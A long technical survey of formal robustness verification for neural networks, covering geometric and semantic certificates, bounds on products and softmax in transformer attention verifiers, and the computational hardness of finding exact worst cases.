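To rotate an image, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out where each one came from in the original. The answer is usually a point between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. With *bilinear interpolation*, the value at a point (u, v) is an average of the four surrounding pixels, weighted by closeness:

I(u, v) = Σ p_kl · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|)

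where p_kl is the original pixel at position (k, l). A point a quarter of the way from a black pixel to a white one in the same row gets the value 0.25. As the angle grows, the point travels across the original image, and the new pixel may go from black to white and back to grey within a few degrees. No straight line follows such a curve closely. A shift by a fraction of a pixel needs the same interpolation.

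A second obstacle is that when a verifier based on linear relaxation certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every mixture of them (their convex hull), as the Semantify-NN paper proves. For brightness without clipping, this adds no images to the set, because a mixture of two brightened versions of an image is another brightened version. But a mixture of two rotated images is not a rotated image. For example, superimposing a minus sign and the same sign turned by 90° gives a faint plus sign. A classifier that recognises it as a plus can't pass verification over the whole range of rotations at once, even if it classifies every rotated minus sign correctly.

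Splitting the range is therefore unavoidable. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, Semantify-NN certified an average of only 0.008° without splitting. Plain splitting would have required an estimated 40,000 pieces, so Semantify-NN let groups of pieces share part of the computation. This raised the average to 10.65°, still far below the 30.81° at which the attack succeeded. On a traffic-sign network, the certified and attack figures were much closer, at 31.53° and 33.43°.

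*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents a better way to bound a rotated image's pixel values. If a verifier bounds every sine, product and maximum in the rotation formula separately, the errors accumulate before the image reaches the classifier. The paper's system, DeepG, instead treats each pixel value as a single function of the angle and looks for one straight line below that function and one above it.

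In one example, DeepG bounds the value of a pixel in a handwritten digit that is rotated by up to 45°. It first samples a few angles φ, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, where the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming then finds the line that stays below all five points with the smallest average gap, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel is brighter than 1.

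DeepG therefore computes how far the line could rise above the true curve between the samples. It uses a Lipschitz bound, a proven limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change with the angle, and subdivides the range until the answer is accurate enough. Here the line is too high by at most 0.10, so DeepG lowers it by that amount to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a sound lower bound for every angle in the range. DeepG constructs the upper line in the same way, then passes both lines to an ordinary verifier.

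The gain over interval bounds was large. The certified rates below are calculated over the correctly classified images in a random sample of 100 test images. The networks had been trained on transformed and adversarially altered images.

| Dataset and change | Interval bounds | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Handwritten digits, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0.0% | 77.0% |
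| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

For the shifted digits, a random attack fooled the network on 1% of images, and another 22% were neither fooled nor certified. Training mattered as much as the bounds did, since an ordinarily trained network could be certified on only 12% of images under the same shifts. Balunovic and colleagues also certified 91.1% of images for a residual network with 312,000 neurons, but only for rotations of up to 2°, and certification took an average of 528 seconds per image.

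### Faster bounds and moving cameras

Later work divides roughly between speed and precision. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) returned to interval bounds, which are fast enough to compute for a very large number of tiny pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) used several line segments per pixel instead of one, which gives tighter bounds but is slower. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) kept DeepG's lines but replaced its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

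Verifying rotation is close to a solved problem for handwritten digits, but not for photographs. On digits rotated by up to 30°, Cohen and colleagues cut the time per image from DeepG's 210.72 seconds to 0.40, though part of that speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on ordinary processors. Both methods certified 98 of 100 test images, which was every digit that the network had labelled correctly. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, the new method certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5° on a network without special training.

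A change of viewpoint is more complicated, because nearer parts of a scene shift and grow more than distant ones. For a flat object such as a road sign, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the fact that a 3 × 3 matrix H relates any two views. A point (u₀, v₀) in the first view appears in the second at

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

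with a similar formula for v. The denominator accounts for depth, and in a plain rotation or shift of the picture it is constant. They derive H from the position and angles of the camera, then bound each pixel much as DeepG does. They describe the result as the first formal verification of such perspective changes.

The certified rates are low. When the camera turned sideways by up to 5°, they certified 25 of 100 handwritten digits and 7 of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They certified no traffic signs under any of six camera motions, although many of those runs timed out. They also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. Its answer provably stayed the same on 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% when the camera turned by up to 1°. Durand and colleagues take such results as evidence of real weaknesses. They may be right, but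 the linear bounds also include images that no camera movement could produce, so a failed proof does not show that the network fails on a real view.

These geometric certificates are for fully connected and convolutional networks. In principle the same bounds could be used in a vision transformer, because its first step is a linear map of each patch, but the attention heads that follow would be difficult to handle. Verifiers currently struggle with those heads even under pixel noise. The vision-transformer benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses models with two or three layers and lets each colour value change by a single level. GeoRobust, a 2023 method cited by Durand and colleagues, avoids analysing the network layer by layer and instead applies Lipschitz optimisation to the network's response to the transformation. Such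 a method is sound only if it uses a valid limit on how quickly that response can change, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Another option is to sample transformations at random.

Deterministically certifying a vision transformer against whole-pixel shifts requires no new theory. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) tested transformers designed to give the same answer after a shift. Their answers stayed the same in every case under an attack that picked the worst of a sample of shifts of up to 15 pixels. This doesn't prove robustness, because the attack tried only a sample. But there are only 31 × 31 = 961 such shifts, so running the model on all of them would prove whether its answer stays the same for any one photograph.

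### Shape, size and style

No formula turns a photograph of a round dumpling into one of a triangular dumpling. Earlier work used generative models for such changes, but these models need training data for each kind of change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in words instead.

A vision-language model has one encoder for images and another for text, both of which output vectors of length 1. Training makes the vectors of matching images and captions similar. To classify a photograph, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and picks the class whose prompt vector u_c has the largest inner product with the image vector z. The margin of class c over a rival y is therefore z · (u_c − u_y), which is linear in z.

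Two prompts that differ only in a descriptor, say with and without the word "triangular", define the change. Their vectors span a plane. The method splits z into a part of length r inside this plane and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It leaves the remainder alone and turns the part in the plane through an angle φ towards the second prompt:

γ(φ) = r (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. On this path the margin takes the form

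m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

with constants that follow directly from the vectors. Suppose that a photograph starts at φ = 0 and its margin over one rival is 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ + 0.01. The margin starts at 0.04 and reaches zero at about 48.4°, where the rival draws level. Solving this equation for every pair of classes gives all the angles at which the prediction can change. The answer is exact for the path, with no relaxation and no splitting.

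Triangularity has no natural unit, so the end of the path has to be chosen. Yang and colleagues take it from either the second prompt or a reference image, and rescale the path to run from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a photograph of gyoza keeps its label up to 0.77 on the path to "triangular", after which the label changes to samosa. On the path to "soft", the label changes to dumplings at 0.63, and on the path to "on a plate", it stays gyoza throughout.

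To see whether such paths resemble real changes, they collected or generated sequences of images in which one attribute gradually changes. They fitted an arc through each sequence's image vectors, then measured the share of the arc and of their own path on which the label stayed the same. For changes of colour in generated pet pictures, the two shares differed on average by 6.9 percentage points with prompts alone and 4.1 with a reference image. An older method, which blends two photographs in a straight line, was off by 12.6. For aircraft seen from different viewpoints, both versions of the new method were off by about 27 points. They report that their method consistently beats the older one, but with prompts alone it did slightly worse on aircraft backgrounds, 14.9 against 13.0. The comparison with real photographs is also partly circular, because the model under test helped to order them.

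The guarantee covers a path of embedding vectors, and a point on that path may not correspond to any photograph (the embedding gap), whereas every point on the path in the brightness example is an image that one could feed to the network. The model tested, CLIP ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, but its image encoder runs only once, on the original photograph, so the guarantee does not cover how its attention heads would respond to a triangular gyoza. The guarantee also assumes that cosine similarity to a prompt measures how strongly an image has the attribute, and that changing the attribute leaves z⊥ unchanged.

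Yang and colleagues allow for error by asking whether the label also holds for every vector within a distance δ of the path. It does if the margin over each rival y is greater than δ‖u_c − u_y‖. They do not measure δ for real images and instead try a range of values. They formally assume that δ is at least the distance between any matching image and text vector, which is very strict if taken literally. Since γ(φ) has length 1, the margin can never exceed ‖u_c − u_y‖, so the condition fails for every δ of 1 or more. Unit vectors are at least 1 apart when their cosine similarity is 0.5 or less, and matching images and captions in CLIP commonly score around 0.3. A smaller δ would be enough if it only had to cover the distance from the path to the vectors of real altered photographs, but that distance is unknown. Yang and colleagues advise against treating their certificates as guarantees for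 arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

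## Bounding self-attention over a set of inputs

Given a perturbation set, a verifier has to carry it through the model's attention heads. By the time the set reaches a head, every token's vector may vary, along with its query, key and value. The verifier must bound the scores, then the attention weights, then the output, and any looseness in one bound carries over into the next.

### Products of two varying numbers

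An attention score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and the key. Call one coordinate of the query x and the matching coordinate of the key y, and suppose the verifier already knows that x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either:

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

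The right-hand side is linear in x and y, although xy is not. Starting from x − l_x and u_y − y instead gives an upper bound:

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

A plain ReLU network doesn't need bounds on the product of two varying numbers, because it only multiplies varying numbers by fixed weights, which is a linear operation. Its only nonlinear step has a single input, so a verifier can bound it with one line above the curve and one below. The product of two varying numbers forms a saddle-shaped surface over a rectangle, curving upwards in one direction and downwards in another. A tangent plane cuts through this surface, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

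Linear bounds can be tighter than interval bounds because x and y usually depend on the same input, and linear bounds keep track of that dependence. Suppose x = 1 + t and y = 2 − t, where t is an input change between −0.5 and 0.5. Then xy ranges from 1.25 to 2.25. Interval arithmetic ignores the shared t and multiplies the endpoints, which gives a range from 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. The linear lower bound is 1.5(1 + t) + 0.5(2 − t) − 0.75 = 1.75 + t, whose minimum is 1.25, the exact minimum of xy. The linear upper bound is 2.25 + 2t, whose maximum is 3.25. This is better than 3.75 but still far above the true maximum of 2.25.

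Adding up these bounds over all coordinates and dividing by √d gives a lower and an upper bound on each score.

### From scores to attention weights

Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, and a perturbation can move each score by up to 0.5. Before the perturbation, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Bounding the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately gives loose bounds on the attention weights. For the first key, exp(s₁) lies between 4.48 and 12.18, and the sum of the three exponentials lies between 6.74 and 18.31. Dividing the first range by the second gives a weight between 0.245 and 1.808, even though a softmax weight cannot exceed 1. The upper bound is too high because it uses s₁ = 2.5 in the numerator and s₁ = 1.5 in the denominator.

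Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s₁) removes the contradiction:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + exp(s₃ − s₁))

The weight a₁ rises with s₁ and falls as s₂ or s₃ rises. It is therefore smallest at s₁ = 1.5, s₂ = 1.5 and s₃ = 0.5, where it equals 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.368) = 0.422, and largest at s₁ = 2.5, s₂ = 0.5 and s₃ = −0.5, where it equals 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.050) = 0.844. Its exact range is [0.422, 0.844]. The same calculation gives [0.107, 0.468] for the second weight and [0.035, 0.212] for the third. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the calculation for any number of keys in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*.

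If attention robustness means robustness of the attention weights, these intervals are already a result. They guarantee that the first key always gets at least 42% of the attention, but not that it always gets the largest share, because the first two intervals overlap. The score bounds settle that question here. Since s₁ is always at least 1.5 and s₂ is always at most 1.5, the second key can at most tie with the first.

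### From weights to the output

If the three keys have the values 1, 0 and −1, the head's output is a₁ − a₃, which is 0.575 before the perturbation. A verifier that uses each weight's interval separately computes a lower bound of 0.422 − 0.212 = 0.210 on the output.

The true minimum is higher. The first weight only falls to 0.422 if s₂ is 1.5, while the third only rises to 0.212 if s₂ is 0.5, and one score cannot be both. Over all scores within the stated ranges, the output is lowest at s₁ = 1.5, s₂ = 1.5 and s₃ = 0.5:

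(e^1.5 − e^0.5) / (e^1.5 + e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 2.833 / 10.612 = 0.267

Requiring the weights to add up to one would not have closed the gap. The weights 0.422, 0.366 and 0.212 add up to one, and each lies within its interval, but no scores in the box produce all three together.

In a real head, the values vary too. If each value could move by 0.1 independently of the scores, the minimum would fall by exactly 0.1, to 0.167, because the weights add up to one. Bounding each product separately gives a lower bound of 0.422 × 0.9 − 0.468 × 0.1 − 0.212 × 1.1 = 0.100. If the model needed an output of at least 0.15 to keep its label, a verifier using this looser bound would return "unknown" for a robust input.

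### The first verifier

Shi and colleagues put all of this together for the first time in 2020. Their verifier is now history, but researchers still use it as the baseline, and its product bounds had no serious competitor for years. It handles a head as follows:

1. Write a lower and an upper bound on every query, key and value as linear functions of the perturbed word embeddings.
2. Combine them with the two product bounds above to get linear bounds on each score.
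3. Bound the exponential of each score from above by the straight line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent, and add up the results over all keys.
4. Bound the reciprocal of that sum in the same way, and multiply it by the exponential, again with the product bounds. This gives linear bounds on each attention weight.
5. Multiply the weights by the values, with the product bounds once more, and add up.

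Step 4 multiplies by the reciprocal instead of dividing because linear bounds on a product are easier to check. When a plane bounds a product from below, the gap between them is smallest at a corner of the rectangle, so checking the four corners proves that the bound is valid. For a quotient x/y, the smallest gap can lie in the interior, and no similarly simple check exists.

In step 3, the lower bound on the sum of exponentials must stay above zero because the verifier later divides by that sum. The tangent to the exponential at a point d has the value e^d(l − d + 1) at the left end l of the range, which is positive only if d is less than l + 1. When a score has a wide range, Shi and colleagues therefore move the tangent point towards the left end. This keeps the bound positive, but the tangent then fits the rest of the curve badly.

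The verifier ultimately computes a linear lower bound w·x + b on the margin, where x is the perturbed embedding. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the original embedding x₀, the minimum of this bound is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₂. Over a box, ‖w‖₁ replaces ‖w‖₂. The *certified radius* is the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that the margin is positive.

There are two ways to compute such a linear bound. A forward pass computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before, which is fast but gives loose bounds. A backward pass starts at the neuron of interest and substitutes the formulas of earlier layers one at a time, so that positive and negative terms can cancel. In a transformer, the backward pass requires a lot of computation because every position depends on every other position. Shi and colleagues use the forward pass inside attention layers and the backward pass elsewhere. On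 a reduced model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, using the backward pass throughout took 140 seconds and gave an average ℓ2 radius of 0.947. Their combination took 26 seconds and gave 0.946, while a forward pass alone took 12 seconds and gave 0.599.

The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers and four heads per layer, trained from scratch to classify reviews from Yelp and SST, a collection of sentences about films, as positive or negative. The perturbation set was a ball around the embedding of one word, with all other words held fixed. The table gives ℓ2 radii averaged over the word positions of ten correctly classified sentences per setting. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction.

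| Dataset and layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval bounds, each extra layer shrinks the certified radius by a factor of several hundred or more, so by the third layer they certify almost nothing beyond the original sentence. Linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp they still lose most of their radius between one layer and three. The distance to the nearest word that flips the label hardly changes over the same range. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the bounds rather than the models, but it doesn't prove it, because a ball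 also contains vectors that belong to no word, and some of those may flip the label at a smaller distance.

These results also depend on a change to *layer normalisation*, which a standard transformer applies repeatedly. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and Shi and colleagues left out the division. To bound the standard deviation from below, a verifier has to bound squares from below, and that bound is zero whenever the number being squared could be positive or negative. Dividing by something that might be nearly zero then makes the upper bounds very loose. On the one-layer Yelp model, leaving out the division raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.019 to 0.483 and lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.5%. The change seems sensible for anyone who trains a model with verification in mind, but it doesn't help certify an existing model.

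Shi and colleagues also used the radii to rank words by importance. If the model is sensitive to a word, that word should have a small certified radius. They compared the rankings with SST's human ratings of how positive or negative individual words are. In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest radii (relative to the length of their embeddings) were on average 0.57 from neutral, on a scale where 2 is the maximum, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients. The difference was greater for the words ranked least important, which averaged 0.01 by certified radius and 0.40 by gradient. The certified radius is therefore a kind of saliency score for words that covers a whole region, whereas a gradient describes a single point. But it measures the sensitivity of the prediction, and the experiment did not check whether attention weights ranked the words similarly.

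### Choosing the planes during the proof

The product bounds above are not the only ones of their kind. Neither u_x − x nor u_y − y can be negative, and multiplying them gives another lower bound:

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

In the same way, u_x − x and y − l_y give another upper bound:

xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

Shi and colleagues proved that their planes have the smallest possible average gap to xy over the rectangle. Their proof also shows that these alternatives have the same average gap, so the researchers picked one of each pair.

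The choice can matter a great deal in a particular proof. In the example with x = 1 + t and y = 2 − t, their upper bound allowed values up to 3.25. The alternative gives 1.5(1 + t) + 1.5(2 − t) − 2.25 = 2.25 for every t, which is the exact maximum. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point. A proof succeeds or fails at the input where the margin is smallest, so the gap at that input matters rather than the average gap.

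Because the location of that input isn't known in advance, Huang and colleagues do not fix the choice of planes beforehand. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so they give each product in the network one adjustable weight for its lower planes and another for its upper planes. They use gradient descent on these weights to raise the final bound on the margin. The proof is sound for any weights the search finds, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

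They also tried a second family of bounds, which uses tangent planes to the tightest convex quadratic function that stays below xy. The quadratic's average gap from xy is one third smaller than that of any plane, but a verifier that works with linear bounds has to use the tangent planes, which lose this advantage. In the experiments, this variant usually did worse than the weighted averages, and on one-layer SST models it also did worse on average than the 2020 method.

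The weighted averages produced modest gains. Huang and colleagues used the set-up of Shi and colleagues, with newly trained models and 20 sentences from each dataset. The average ℓ2 radius rose from 0.1300 to 0.1415 (about 9%) on three-layer Yelp models, from 0.2706 to 0.2786 (about 3%) on three-layer SST models, and by half a percent on one-layer SST models. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues claim to verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that the radius was larger than before in more than 85% of cases.

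For a three-layer network, the search can also take 25 minutes for a single word in a single sentence. Finding a certified radius takes about 15 attempts, and each attempt at a fixed radius takes up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the baseline.

### A tighter softmax

Wei and colleagues worked on the softmax rather than the products. They noticed that the usual chain of linear bounds can be looser than a constant bound. In experiments with 16 artificial scores, each free to move by 1, the linear upper bound on a small attention weight had an average error at least ten times that of the constant upper bound, the one that gave 0.844 above. With 128 scores, the error was more than a hundred times as large. This is a problem for long inputs, where most attention weights are small.

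The requirement that the tangents stay above zero is at least partly responsible for the looseness of the bound. In the three-key example, the difference s₂ − s₁ ranges from −2 to 0, and s₃ − s₁ from −3 to −1. The rule for sliding the tangents places both so that they reach zero at the left end of these ranges. There the lower bound on the denominator is just 1, so the upper bound on the weight is also 1, which is useless because it holds for every attention weight.

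Wei and colleagues do better by approximating only once. The attention weight is the reciprocal of the denominator, which is a convex function of the scores. The verifier keeps the denominator exact and replaces only the reciprocal with a straight line between its endpoints, which gives a curved upper bound that is provably tighter than the linear one. Taking logarithms improves the bound further. The logarithm of an attention weight is a concave function of the scores, so the verifier can keep it exact and replace only the exponential that turns it back into a weight with a straight line.

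At the centre of the box, where the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the true first weight is 0.665. The linear chain gives an upper bound of 0.787, an error of 0.122. The straight line across the reciprocal gives 0.730, an error of 0.065, and the straight line across the exponential gives 0.699, an error of 0.034. Wei and colleagues found that moving from the second bound to the third also roughly halved the error across their artificial data.

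A verifier that propagates linear bounds cannot use a curved bound directly, but it can replace a concave upper bound with a tangent plane, which never falls below it. The plane is looser than the curved bound, but the verifier approximates only once, instead of separately for each exponential, the sum and the reciprocal.

Wei and colleagues tested the planes on three handwritten-digit classifiers. The certified rates below are shares of the first 500 test images, and the perturbation set is a pixel box. The last column gives the rate for the best of their three new pairs of bounds.

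| Network (accuracy) | Radius | Linear chain | Best new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 4/256 | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Small (89.2%) | 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| Medium (98.2%) | 4/256 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Medium (98.2%) | 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Large (99%) | 4/256 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Large (99%) | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |

Changing only the softmax bound quadrupled the certified rate of the medium network at the larger radius. No single pair of bounds was best on every image. Running all the old and new pairs certified 2,628 of the 4,500 combinations of image, network and radius, compared with 2,572 for the best pair alone. The effect was slight on a small text classifier. The certified rate rose from 26.4% to 28.2% at an embedding radius of 0.16, and all the methods gave the same result at 0.02 and 0.04.

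"Large" is relative here. Each digit classifier has a single attention layer, and a fully connected layer first compresses the image into two or four vectors, so each softmax takes only two or four scores. Judging from the artificial data, the bounds might help more on longer sequences, but the sequences in these networks are too short to test this.

### A one-step bound that goes wrong

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *GaLileo*, object to splitting the softmax into simpler functions because the split loses track of how its inputs interact, so they bound it in one step. For the lower bound, they start at the corner of the score box where the weight is smallest and give each score its own slope. This slope is the smaller of the softmax's steepness at that corner and its average steepness as that score crosses its range with the others fixed. Treating the scores one at a time keeps the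 work proportional to the number of keys, whereas treating all scores together case by case would make it grow exponentially.

The formula printed for the lower bound is not sound, as the three-key example shows. The first weight has a minimum of 0.422. From there, raising s₁ alone across its range adds 0.243, lowering s₂ alone adds 0.154, and lowering s₃ alone adds 0.046. In each case the average slope is the smaller of the two, so the formula adds these gains. At the corner where all three scores have moved, it gives a lower bound of 0.422 + 0.243 + 0.154 + 0.046 = 0.865, but the weight there is 0.844. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains because a weight already close to one has little room left to grow. The error in the printed proof is in the step that separates the scores, which does not account for this.

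Zhang and colleagues report larger certified radii than Shi and colleagues in nearly every setting, at about the same speed. The largest ratio between the two in their tables is 2.91, not the 3.24 given in the abstract. Unless their software uses a different formula from the one in the paper, their radii do not count as certificates. An invalid lower bound can inflate a radius by certifying too much.

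Their tables are still useful for the baseline results, which cover much deeper models than Shi and colleagues tested. For SST models with vectors of length 128, the baseline's average ℓ2 radius was 0.328 with three layers, 0.083 with six and 0.0037 with twelve. The radius shrinks almost ninetyfold from three layers to twelve, while Huang and colleagues gained only a few percent from better product bounds.

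Zhang and colleagues also tested three small vision transformers on handwritten digits. The average ℓ∞ radius was 0.00068 with two layers and about 0.00001 with four, and the formula used may overstate these values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0039, so both averages are smaller than the smallest possible change to a stored image.

### The exact minimum over a box of scores

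The three-key example had an exact answer, 0.267, and it is possible to compute such answers for any number of keys. This is the idea of *Vertex-Softmax*, the 2026 paper by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi. The argument needs only one derivative. If o is the head's output, then raising the score of key j by a tiny amount changes o at the rate

∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

Attention weights are positive, so the sign of the output's derivative with respect to a key's score depends only on whether that key's value vⱼ lies above or below the output o. Raising the score of a key with a value below o lowers the output, and so does reducing the score of a key with a value above o. At the minimum, every key with a value below o must therefore have its highest possible score, and every key with a value above o its lowest.

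To find where the output falls among the values, the verifier sorts the keys by value and tries each place to cut the list in two. With three keys there are two cuts. If only the key with value −1 gets its highest score, the output is 0.364. If the key with value 0 also gets its highest score, the output is 0.267, which is the minimum. A box of scores for 197 tokens has 2¹⁹⁷ corners, but the verifier only has to check 196 of them. If the values vary independently of the scores, the verifier follows the same procedure using each key's lowest possible value.

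This difference can determine whether a proof succeeds. If the label in the three-key example were safe whenever the output stayed above 0.25, the exact minimum of 0.267 would certify it, but the bound of 0.210 from separate intervals would not.

The minimum is exact only if the scores vary independently within their ranges. Real scores all depend on the same perturbed input, so many combinations of scores in the box can never occur. Including them loosens the bound, and a better treatment of the softmax cannot remove this looseness. Finding the exact minimum over the inputs themselves is much harder.

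### What these experiments perturb, and how large the models are

In the text experiments, the perturbation set is nearly always a norm ball around word embeddings. Shi and colleagues perturb one or two words, as do Huang and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues perturb up to five. Perturbing more words makes the radii much smaller. On a three-layer SST model, Zhang and colleagues report an average ℓ2 radius of 0.149 for two words and 0.047 for five, using the words that were most vulnerable individually. Wei and colleagues let the embedding of the whole sentence vary within a box. The image experiments use small changes to pixels.

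None of these sets is semantic in the sense of preserving meaning. A certified radius around "good" does not establish whether "decent" lies within it. The last column of the table for Shi and colleagues relates the radii to actual words, but only to words that change the model's prediction.

The bounds do not require a norm ball, though. A verifier could bound every query, key and value by linear functions of a single brightness parameter θ, carry these functions through the same five steps, and evaluate the result over a range of θ. With one parameter in place of thousands of pixels, many more terms could cancel, as they did for x = 1 + t and y = 2 − t. The papers discussed here do not use this approach.

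The models are tiny by the standards of 2026. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that pre-trained models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, were too hard to verify tightly. Six years later, Huang and colleagues stopped at three layers, citing the limits of current verification techniques and of their graphics processors. The vision transformers in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark also have at most three layers.

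## When the exact worst case of attention can be computed

When a verifier's bound is too weak to certify an input, either the model is fragile or the bound is loose. The exact worst case would show which. Whether it can be computed depends on what makes attention hard to verify, which two papers from 2026 explain differently.

### Softmax or product

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the looseness of standard verification bounds to the softmax. In a standard verifier based on linear bounds, they replaced the treatment of the softmax with their exact optimum over a box of attention scores. On small models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3% to 77.8% at a pixel radius of 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

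Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the difficulty comes from the attention score, not the softmax. The score multiplies a varying query by a varying key.

I think the two claims are mostly compatible, because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi explain why existing verifiers give loose bounds, while Ataei asks how much computation any method would need to find the exact answer. Both papers show that sorting is enough to find the exact worst case when the scores vary freely within a box, so the softmax alone cannot make the exact problem hard.

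Ataei studies a single head with fixed weights. Each token can vary within its own set, and the aim is to find the largest possible output at one position, measured along one fixed direction. That direction could be the one in which the head contributes to a class margin. If vⱼ is the value of token j along this direction, the output is

o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The difficulty of finding its maximum depends on what is allowed to vary:

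| What varies | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in a box, values fixed | Easy, by sorting |
| Keys in boxes or ellipsoids, query fixed | Polynomial time, by root-finding |
| Every token, each from its own list | Polynomial time, by root-finding for each candidate query |
| Query and one key, in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score range between 1.12 and 2 | NP-hard even to approximate closely |

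### A graph problem inside two tokens

The hardness proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many of its lines as possible run between the groups. The problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P = NP. Ataei builds a head with two tokens whose worst case reveals the answer. A slightly simplified version works like this:

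1. The key token has one coordinate for each point of the graph, which can vary between −1 and 1. A coordinate of 1 puts the point in one group, and −1 puts it in the other.
2. The query token has one coordinate for each line, also between −1 and 1.
3. For each line, the head subtracts the key coordinate at one end from the one at the other end and multiplies the difference by the query coordinate. The score is the sum of these products, divided by a constant.
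4. The key token has a value of 1. The query token also serves as a key, with a score of 0 and a value of 0.

The score is linear in each coordinate, so it reaches its maximum at some combination of the endpoints of the coordinates' ranges. A line within a group then adds nothing to the sum, because its two ends have the same coordinate. The coordinates at the ends of a line between the groups differ by 2 or −2, and the query coordinate can match the sign of this difference, so the line adds 2. The largest sum is therefore twice the maximum cut.

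In a triangle, at most two of the three lines can run between the groups, so the largest sum is 4. Dividing by 6 gives a score of 0.667, so the output is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.667)) = 0.661. The worst case is easy to find for a triangle, but a fast method that found it for every such head would also solve the maximum-cut problem for every graph. The difficulty is in finding the highest score, since the softmax only turns a higher score into a higher output.

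Approximating the worst case closely can be just as hard. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound the worst case of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range. Such a method would approximate the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038, and an earlier theorem rules out any factor below 17/16 (1.0625) under the same assumption.

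These theorems are about artificial heads, so they do not show that heads in trained models are hard to verify. They also depend on boxes, whose corners represent the possible groupings. For balls, Ataei shows that the two-token case with fixed values is easy when the balls are centred at zero, but leaves the general case open.

### Root-finding with a fixed query

If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one varying token, and the problem becomes much easier. To find out whether the output can exceed some number λ, multiply both sides of o > λ by the sum of exponentials, which is positive. The condition becomes

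Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) > 0

Each term now involves a single token, so the largest possible sum is

H(λ) = Σⱼ max exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ)

where each maximum runs over the allowed versions of token j. If H(λ) is positive, some input gives an output above λ. If it is negative, no input does. H falls steadily as λ rises, so it crosses zero exactly once, and the crossing point is the worst case.

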